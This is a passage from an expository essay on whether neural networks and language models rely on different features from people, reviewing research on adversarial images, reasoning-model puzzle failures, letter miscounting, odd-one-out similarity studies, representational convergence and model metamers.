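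Buckner's main point is that a pattern can be an *artefact*, a regular by-product of the way an instrument responds to the world, rather than random noise or a fact about the thing being studied. For example, the bright streaks of lens flare in a photograph show where the light is coming from, but they aren't part of the scene, and their shape depends largely on the lens. Buckner also describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. During Buckner's time in the country, the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

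There are also real patterns that people can't perceive. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so plumage that looks drab to us may be vivid to them. A bird that chooses a mate by those colours is responding to a real difference in the feathers. A pattern that people can't see may therefore be a property of the object rather than an artefact, though predicting well isn't enough to show that it is.

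Whether something counts as an artefact also depends partly on what someone wants to know. A faint trace of the camera might be what an investigator needs to find out where a photograph came from, but useless to someone who wants to identify the animal in it. It can also depend on what the image's maker intended. J. J. Abrams filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so they are part of the picture.

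### What evidence would separate the explanations

If an adversarial example exploits only an accident of one network's training, it shouldn't fool other networks, and they should learn nothing useful from training on it. Nakkiran's specially made examples fit this description, but the usual kind don't. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks that had learned from mislabelled pictures on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had assembled to resemble CIFAR-10. The networks got 55% right after training with random labels and 44% after training with shifted ones, so the patterns they had learned weren't limited to the original test photographs.

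Buckner recommends detecting artefacts of a particular method by *triangulation*, studying the same data with several methods and giving more trust to the patterns that all of them find. Li and colleagues in effect did this, and their results suggest that the patterns label-trained networks use are artefacts. The evidence is not conclusive, because the other methods can miss a real pattern. For example, a colour that only birds can see would fail triangulation if a bird's vision were compared only with people's.

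Triangulation would also fail to expose an artefact that was already in the photographs, such as a trace left by cameras or image compression, because every method would find it. Buckner's other suggestion, to look for effects of deliberate intervention, is more useful here. Medication might have stopped the migraine aura, but it would not have changed the forest. To test a faint pattern that predicts "cat", researchers could photograph the same cats with different cameras, and then with one camera before and after trimming their fur. The pattern would probably be an artefact if it changed with the camera but not with the fur, and it would be a fact about cats that people can't see if it changed with the fur whichever camera was used.

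Researchers need to test superposition separately, by giving a network more room to store its features while keeping the training data the same. If interference is the main cause of adversarial examples, the network should become harder to fool without losing accuracy. If the main cause is faint but useful patterns in the data, extra room should help little, because using those patterns would still improve the network's predictions. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, extra room removed the adversarial examples completely, but that task had no faint patterns. To run the test on real photographs, researchers would need a way to control superposition throughout a network, which Gorton and Lewis did not have.

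## Does a surprising error show that the network uses different features?

Few of the people who conclude that networks use different features from ours have trained a network on mislabelled pictures or counted its attention heads. Most have seen a strange mistake and reasoned from it, roughly like this:

1. A system that used the features people use would make the kinds of mistake that people anticipate.
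2. Deep networks make kinds of mistake that nobody anticipated.
3. So deep networks use other features.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and some researchers have drawn it. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) quotes one group who took adversarial examples to reveal "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". He thinks they concluded this too quickly, because a system can fail for reasons that have little to do with what it has learned.

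### Competence and performance

*Competence* is what a system can do in principle, and *performance* is what it does under particular conditions. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who knows the grammar may still say "I swimmed yesterday", or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, because their memory or attention fails.

Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But when researchers show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if it surprised them. This suggests that they drop toys because they are clumsy, even though they know that things fall. The same approach can also provide evidence of a difference between minds. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught one, Nim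 Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar.

Firestone wants researchers to treat networks in the same way. They can impose a human limitation on the network or a machine's limitation on people, and where neither is possible they can adapt the task to each. In one of his examples, people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch got slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When others chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy fell sharply too. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021)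 discusses how such a human bias can distort the interpretation of results. The network still needed different patches, so the parts of the picture that helped it probably differed from those that helped people.

One difference between people and networks remained after Firestone's checks. Nine convolutional networks did little better than guessing at whether two abstract shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and neither eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the gap. Other researchers had attributed the failure to such networks' lack of feedback connections. Funke and colleagues later reported that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback, so some networks without it may not fail this way.

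*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers often warn that a language model may score well on a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. They rarely consider that a model may have the ability and still score badly. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that can't produce its answer in the format a test requires may still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

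Anyone can blame any failure on the conditions, so that explanation is worth taking seriously only if removing the supposed obstacle also removes the failure.

### Counting letters

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting letters in words, such as the r's in "strawberry". A language model may receive such a word as one, two or three tokens. Each token is represented by its number in a long list, not by its letters, so the network has to learn its spelling indirectly, from texts that mention it. A person who had only heard a word spoken would have a similar problem. One can test this explanation by putting spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token, and checking whether the model then counts correctly.

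In a sense, the network does use different features when it miscounts the letters in "strawberry". People count letters by looking at them, but the network must use something else, because engineers prepared the text in a way that leaves it no letters to look at. This difference doesn't show that the network's grasp of what strawberries are, or of how to count, rests on alien features.

### The Illusion of Thinking

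A dispute in 2025 concerned limits on output. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

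The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size they also started to write less reasoning, though they were well within their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit procedure for solving the puzzles didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that such models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

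*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes the models' failures to the design of the experiment. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model working on the Tower of Hanoi wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. A scoring program marks such an answer wrong even if the model could have finished it. The comment also reports a mistake in the river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three.

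The point about length is a good one for tall towers, since twenty disks take more than a million moves. It is weaker for the puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap places. The models' accuracy collapsed on that puzzle too, although swapping $n$ checkers of each colour takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, which is only 120 for ten of each.

Both sides can accept a simpler explanation, which is that even a small error rate makes a long task hard to finish without a mistake. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time. It will then complete five disks (31 moves) without a mistake 73% of the time, seven disks (127 moves) 28% of the time, and ten disks (1,023 moves) about 0.003% of the time. The results would look like a sudden loss of ability, even though only the length of the task had changed. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.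 But a person who knew the procedure would probably also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves, and we wouldn't conclude from it that they saw the disks differently from other people.

### Mistakes people don't expect of themselves

People use human features by definition, and their own mistakes still surprise them. In a visual illusion, for example, someone who sees two equal lines as unequal usually has to measure them to believe they are equal. Firestone mentions a photograph of a dress that looked black and blue to some people and white and gold to others, and many were astonished that anyone could see it the other way.

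So the premise that shared features lead to predictable mistakes is false as a general rule. We may still be able to predict the mistakes of a system like us better than those of a system unlike us. But even this weaker claim needs care, because people tend to overrate themselves. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

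Models can also respond to visual illusions as people do. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), researchers showed Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models pictures of illusions, falsely claimed that the side that looks smaller to people was slightly larger, and asked which side looked larger. The models mostly named the side that looks larger to people. On control pictures, Sonnet went along with the false claim about 84% of the time when it named a side, so the illusions overrode a claim it would normally have followed. But these answers may not come from human-like vision, because a model could have learned them from the web.

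### Guessing the machine's answer

If networks and people share features, people should be able to make some sense of the pictures that fool networks. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people. In the first, each person saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they guessed which of two labels AlexNet had chosen. The other label was picked at random from the rest of the set. People agreed with AlexNet 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

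In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them did better than chance. When the researchers just asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine, 90% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks give weight to some of the same features, or at least can do so.

They also suggest why the networks' answers seem strange. People distinguish between looking like something and being it, as when a cloud looks like a dog. The network can't express this distinction because it must pick a label from its list. "Bagel" may be a reasonable choice for the label that best fits an orange-yellow blob.

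*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. The figures of 88% and 90% count everyone who matched the machine more often than chance, which takes only two matches out of 48 patterns. People could therefore be counted as agreeing with the machine while disagreeing with it on nearly every pattern, and 45% of blindfolded people would be counted this way. The table instead gives the average percentage of answers that matched the network's.

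| Images | What people chose from | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label and a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first and second choices | 61.6 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static | Eight images | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small added patch | Two labels | 73.5 | 50 |
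| Objects with an altered surface | Two labels | 59.6 | 50 |

Agreement of 10% is still almost five times what guessing would produce. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people reached this level by using colour or simple shapes to rule out labels. They took ten of the patterns and offered three alternatives that shared some obvious visual quality with each. For a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was 49.8% when the alternatives were random, but fell to 28.5% with these similar ones, close to the 25% expected by chance. The network had assigned its own label more than 99% confidence, with 999 other labels available. The researchers also generated new patterns of coloured static, on which people agreed with the networks no more often than chance.

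This criticism mostly succeeds. People evidently see something in many of these patterns, but it only narrows the options to a group of similar things. The network reaches a single answer using something people either can't see or don't think relevant. Buckner also asks whether people who could recognise such features would use them in their own categories, which we can't tell from their ability to guess a machine's answer.

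Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that the limits of the eye or the screen may prevent it, since the change is often too small to alter the displayed pixels. Dujmović and colleagues reply that many other attacks use visible changes, such as turning an object to an unusual angle.

### Pictures that mislead people too

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to the front of each of ten networks to blur pictures roughly as the human eye does. They then looked for changes to pictures that would fool all ten networks. They showed 38 people the altered pictures, each for about 63 milliseconds, and had them choose between two animals or two vegetables.

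Sometimes neither option was right. For instance, people might have had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered towards "dog". In these cases, they chose the option favoured by the alteration more often than chance. When one option was right, people made more mistakes with the alteration than with the same alteration turned upside down, which distorts the picture to the same degree but hardly affects the networks.

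The effect was small. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of people, and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The alterations were also large enough to notice, up to 32 brightness levels out of 256. When the researchers let another group look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was still 13.5% with the alterations and 8.9% with the upside-down alterations. The researchers acknowledge that some of the effect may therefore come from alterations that covered up useful parts of the animal.

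Their other experiments avoid this problem by using much smaller alterations and no time limit. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, each altered towards a different category, and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. On average, their choice matched the networks' 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. When the alteration changed each pixel value by at most two brightness levels, people's choices matched 52% of the time, while those of a network that had played no part in making the pictures matched 85.3% of the time.

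The question is an odd one to ask about omelettes, and the researchers admit that people may have interpreted it in different ways. But people gave different answers about the same pair of pictures depending on which category the question named, so they can't just have been picking the clearer one.

People and networks could be sensitive to the same faint pattern but give it very different weight. These results leave that possibility open, and the argument from surprising errors doesn't account for it. A person looking at the omelette sees mostly an omelette, and the pattern affects their answer only when nothing else settles it. In the network, the pattern can outweigh everything else. Their errors would then differ enormously even though they share the feature.

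### Networks that resist attack

The evidence for shared features is stronger for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to find small changes to photographs. They showed people each changed photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to sort it into one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

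At the largest size the researchers focused on, image changes made with adversarially trained networks led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size made with a standard network had almost no effect on people. Random changes of that size don't affect people much either, so the adversarially trained networks revealed directions of change that matter to human vision and that nobody had known about.

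The largest of these "small" changes, if spread evenly, would move every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels out of 256, far more than in the panda example. Two unrelated photographs typically differ by only about four times as much. A person who answers "bird" when shown a dog picture changed this much may not be making a mistake, because the picture may now look more like a bird than a dog. People also needed a change about twice as large as the networks did.

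Even adversarially trained networks draw the boundaries between categories differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which two of four such networks confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. They then had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures generated using it. A person's choice matched the majority view of other people about 86% of the time.

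The design made the figure of one half almost inevitable. The two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with whatever a person chose. The four networks therefore had to average about 50%, however human-like they were. A fairer test used 17 other adversarially trained networks that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a typical person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is real, but the pictures were chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind.

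### Who goes looking for the errors

The premise that nobody anticipated these mistakes also has problems. People see a selected sample of networks' errors. Adversarial examples come from programs that search for them, and the exam of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some earlier model had failed. Users post a chatbot's absurd answers and ignore its sensible ones. If a model gives one bizarre answer in every 10,000, a million questions will produce about a hundred for people to share.

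Researchers can't search for human errors the way they search for a network's, because they can't calculate how each pixel of a picture affects a person's answer. When Gaziv and colleagues used networks as a stand-in for the human visual system, they found many changes to pictures that disrupted people's answers. People and networks may therefore seem more different than they are, partly because human errors are harder to find.

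Hindsight can make it hard to tell whether an error was surprising. Once someone has explained tokens, the miscounted letters seem inevitable, and it is unclear whether people had failed to anticipate them or had never thought about the question. Practice also changes which errors people expect. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with coloured static, people got better at matching the machine's answers over just eight trials, although the network and its features stayed the same. The only way to establish that an error was unexpected is to ask people for predictions beforehand, as Vafa and colleagues did.

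### Errors traced inside a model

Researchers can sometimes look for the cause of an error directly. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.8, a mistake people found absurd in systems that could do advanced mathematics. In 2024 the research lab Transluce examined the neurons that were active when a Llama model made this mistake. Some were associated with the September 11 attacks and others with Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed such neurons, the model answered correctly.

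If that is the cause, the network made a surprising error using familiar features. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. People use both orderings all the time, but not to compare decimals.

A reader who tried Transluce's tool described a similar case in a comment on *Introducing Transluce: A Letter from the Founders*. Llama answered that "berry" contains no r's. The active neurons included a group linked to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model gave the correct answer, two. The model presumably received the same tokens both times, so tokens alone can't explain the miscount.

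One person ran that test on one word, and "two" could have been a lucky guess. Suppressing neurons can also change an answer without removing its cause. A convincing trace therefore needs a comparison with random parts of the network, like the one Qu and Gomes made for errors on word problems. They traced those errors to a number that looked relevant but wasn't, and such numbers mislead people too.

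### How much one error is worth

Since neither premise holds without exceptions, it is better to treat a surprising error as evidence than as proof. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the network uses different features from people, $S$ the hypothesis that it shares theirs, and $E$ the error. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing the error:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

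The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It compares how probable the error is under each hypothesis, so an error can be very improbable under both and still be poor evidence. Limits on input and output can produce bizarre errors even when the features are shared. Suppose one kind of bizarre error has a probability of 0.6 if the features differ and 0.3 if they are shared. The ratio is 2, so someone who began with even odds should now think it two-thirds likely that the features differ.

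Selective reporting weakens even this evidence. Suppose a tester tries $n$ unrelated tasks, each with those same probabilities of a bizarre error, and the public hears only that at least one occurred. The chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.4^n$ if the features differ and $1 - 0.7^n$ if they are shared.

| Tasks tried | Chance if features differ | Chance if features are shared | Likelihood ratio | Probability that features differ |
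|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 51% |

Learning that a network made at least one bizarre error in ten tasks tells us almost nothing about whether it uses different features, because such an error was nearly certain whether it does or not. The full record would be much more informative. If the tester reported bizarre errors on six of the ten tasks and none on the other four, the likelihood ratio would be $2^6 \times (0.4/0.7)^4$, or about 6.8, and the probability that the network uses different features would rise to 87%. This assumes that the errors are independent. Six errors that all result from the way a model receives text should count as roughly one.

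### From surprise to features

By itself, a surprising error shows only that the observer was wrong about the system. The observer may have misjudged the format of the input, the length of the answer, how much weight the network gives a familiar feature, or which features it uses.

To conclude that a network uses different features from people, a researcher has to make the other explanations less likely. The researcher can remove suspected limits on input and output to see whether the error persists, and give people the same task under similar conditions. Low error consistency between the network and people can then show that they differ systematically, but not where the difference is. The most direct evidence comes from changing one property of the input, as in the shortcut experiments, and finding that the network's answers change with it while people's don't.

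Image changes that alter a standard classifier's answer barely affect people, and the shifted-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of those changes carry information about the correct category. These classifiers therefore probably do use different features from people, at least in the sense that they rely heavily on patterns that people hardly use. The experiments would support this conclusion equally well if nobody had found the panda error surprising.

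## Comparing what networks and people treat as similar or the same

A network can rely on patterns that people hardly use and still organise the world much as people do. It might recognise dogs from such patterns and yet represent them as similar to wolves and unlike buses. To test whether a network organises the world as people do, researchers compare which things the network and people treat as similar. They also construct things that the network treats as the same and check whether people do too.

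### The odd one out

Psychologists often study concepts with the odd-one-out task. A person sees three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a bus, and picks the one least like the other two, leaving the most similar pair. Nobody tells the person what kind of similarity counts, and the third object supplies the context. A person pairs a dog with a wolf when the third object is a bus, but might pair the dog with a goldfish when the third object is a wolf, if they are thinking about pets.

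Networks can do the same task if there is a number for how similar any two of their representations are. The usual method is to multiply the two lists of values entry by entry and add up the results. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, turn these numbers into probabilities. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of objects $i$ and $j$, the probability that $k$ is the odd one out is

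$$P(k) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose the dog and the wolf have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0 with the bus. The bus is then the odd one out with a probability of $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1)$, or about 0.79, and the dog and the wolf have about 0.11 each. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the similarities, so adding 5 to all three similarities would leave the probabilities unchanged.

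Much of the recent work uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. These can form 1.06 billion triplets, and 12,340 people judged about 4.7 million of them. Because people often disagree, even an ideal model would match only about two-thirds of individual answers. Guessing would match one-third, so a score of 60% is high.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) scores networks on this task twice, first using the representation as it is and then after applying a linear transformation fitted to people's answers. The second score can be much higher if the representation contains the information people use but gives it little weight.

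Researchers can also compare all the similarities at once, using *representational similarity analysis*. They make a table of how similar each pair of objects is for the network, make another for people, and correlate the entries. They don't have to guess which unit in the network corresponds to what in a person, because they compare only the pattern of similarities.

### Same choice, different reasons

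A correlation between two tables doesn't show what makes the objects similar in either. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, treated an image classifier called VGG-16 like a participant in a psychology experiment. They computed its choices for 20 million triplets, using 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects, then looked for a short list of *dimensions* that would predict those choices. A dimension is a property an object can have to a greater or lesser degree, such as being round or related to food. They needed 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

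The network's similarity table had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. But raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network judged that most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned how things look, or a mixture of the two. Four other networks had the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

Some dimensions that seemed to match differed when the researchers compared them directly. People and VGG-16 both had an animal dimension, but people's was high for animals in general, while the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. Standard techniques for visualising what a network responds to had made the network's dimensions look coherent. People and the network also often picked the same odd one out using different dimensions.

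The difference may come partly from the task. Someone comparing three photographs has time to think about what the objects are for, whereas VGG-16 was trained only to name them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely mainly on appearance when they are just recognising an object. If so, the study compares people's considered judgements with something closer to recognition in the network.

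### Language models as participants

Researchers can ask a chatbot directly which of three objects is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the 4.7 million THINGS triplets to test two models that are now old. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 photographs. They derived 66 dimensions for each model, the same number an earlier study had found for people.

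They report that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human one. "Strongly" meant a correlation above 0.4, which is a low bar, since at that level one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. But the models' dimensions did capture familiar categories. A simple program that sorted objects into 18 categories, such as animals and vehicles, was right 83.4% of the time using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% using Gemini's, and 87.1% using people's.

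The models lacked some dimensions that matter to people, including "red", "white" and "black". Some of the dimensions they did have, such as "frozen treats" and "livestock", were narrower than people's. GPT-3.5 could hardly have judged by colour, because the descriptions seldom mentioned it, but Gemini had the photographs and still had no dimension for a particular colour.

Other studies of what models can learn from text have found similar results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations learned from text alone predict people's judgments well and resemble patterns of brain activity. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models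 seem to learn a lot from text about what an object is used for, but little about how it looks or feels.

A model's answers may not reflect its internal representations. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures. A similarity table made from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but a table made from its internal representations of the pictures reached only 0.42. One possible reason is that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can predict what a person would say about three objects, even if its image-processing part represents them differently.

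### Robins, penguins and compression

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. For example, they see a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' representations reflect these differences in typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s.

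The researchers first grouped each model's representations of the words into clusters and compared these with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. More than 40 models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. They then measured how close the representation of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. So the models mostly put words in the right groups but did not order them by typicality within a group as people would.

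This is only one way to look for typicality. Most of the results come from the representations at a model's input, before it has processed the word in any context. A model could store the fact that robins are typical birds somewhere else, and Du and colleagues' result with Qwen2-VL suggests that it might answer a direct question about typicality quite well.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a way of grouping items $X$ into clusters $C$ by

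$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where a lower score is better. The first term, $I(X;C)$, is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster provides about which item it is. With eight items in two equal clusters, it is 1 bit, because knowing the cluster halves the number of possibilities. With four clusters of two it is 2 bits. The second term, $D$, measures how spread out the items in each cluster are, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Few clusters make the first term small but usually make the second one large.

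The clusters derived from the models always scored better than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that people give up efficiency for richer meaning. But they made the models' clusters with k-means, which reduces the same spread that $D$ measures. Human categories weren't formed that way, so they would probably have scored worse even if people's concepts were just as compact by some measure suited to people. The weak correlations with typicality are better evidence of a difference between models and people.

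### Retraining networks on human judgments

If networks organise objects differently from people, the reason could be their design or only their training. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by retraining image networks to match human judgments. They first applied a linear transformation to one large network's representations to fit people's answers on THINGS, including how much people disagreed. They then used the adjusted network to answer ten million new triplets of ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to reproduce its answers.

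They also collected new human judgments on three kinds of triplet: three broadly different things, three things from the same category, and two things from one category with one from another. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which the networks chose the same odd one out as most people. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of how reliably people agree with one another.

| Triplet | Networks before | Networks after | People |
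|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different things | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Three things from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Before retraining, the worst network was close to guessing on the first kind of triplet. A standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. After retraining, it placed lizards with other animals. The retrained networks agree with the majority more than people agree with one another, which is possible because the majority's answer is less erratic than any one person's. Without such retraining, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better image networks did before they were retrained, or slightly better.

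The retrained networks also improved at other tasks. When they had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 tests. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. So the missing organisation probably contributed to some of the networks' errors, and networks can acquire it without a new design. The training data came indirectly from people, so the result isn't evidence that networks develop human concepts by themselves.

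### When networks agree with one another

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained with different objectives had quite different representations, and that retraining made them more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that representations converge even without such retraining. Under their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from pictures and another from text.

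This claim is only about networks. Agreement among networks doesn't show that they agree with people, since image classifiers tend to share errors that people mostly don't make.

The main evidence comes from pictures with captions. Researchers give the pictures to an image network and the captions to a language model. For each picture, they find, say, the ten others with the most similar representations. They do the same for its caption, then calculate what fraction of the ten pictures belong with the ten captions. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

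In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways such scores can rise without real convergence. First, measures that compare whole similarity tables give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of values in each representation. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so there are 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

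To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores. They applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. For one common measure of whole tables, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for the overlap between nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

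Gröger and colleagues describe the trend in whole tables as largely gone, though 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while the other measures cover the whole table and depend on its numerical values. The researchers therefore tried a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, directly or through other items, and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also grew with capability, but the growth levelled off when they also required the links' lengths to agree.

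But the shortest set of links always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that such links made up about 88% of those that networks shared, so the supposedly global measure is mostly local. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match over all layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether whole representations converge.

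Critics have pointed out that the overlap between two networks' nearest neighbours collapses in much larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. The ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph might all be dogs in a collection of a thousand pictures, but all spaniels on beaches in a collection of a million. Two networks can agree about the broader similarity without agreeing about the finer one.

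*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that convergence among networks doesn't establish that they represent a single underlying reality. Some of the agreement might come from accidental correlations. Two networks might also agree because both have learned people's habits in choosing what to photograph and what to say about it.

### Metamers

These comparisons all use ordinary objects and pictures. A stricter test is to find what else a network treats as the same as a given picture. Two inputs are *metamers* if they differ physically but a system treats them as the same. People have metamers too. A screen can mix red and green light into a yellow that looks identical to light of a single yellow wavelength, because both have the same effect on the colour-detecting cells in the eye.

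Any system that discards information has metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same output. A layer that only added two pixel values would give the same output for 3 and 5 as for 8 and 0. Discarding information is often useful, since a network that recognises dogs should ignore where the light comes from, but the network may not ignore the same things as people do.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for many networks. They gave a network a photograph $x$ and recorded the activity $f(x)$ at one stage. Then they started with random noise $x'$ and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, leaving the network's weights alone, to reduce

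$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

When this is close to zero, the network is in almost the same state for both images at that stage. In the networks the researchers tested, each stage depends only on the one before, so all the later stages match too, including the final label. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and the network's activity for the two images matched far better than its activity for two random photographs.

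An adversarial example changes the network's label but not what people see. With a metamer of this kind, the network's label stays the same, and people judge whether the image still looks like the same kind of thing, not whether it looks identical to the original. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, people only had to choose the right category out of 16.

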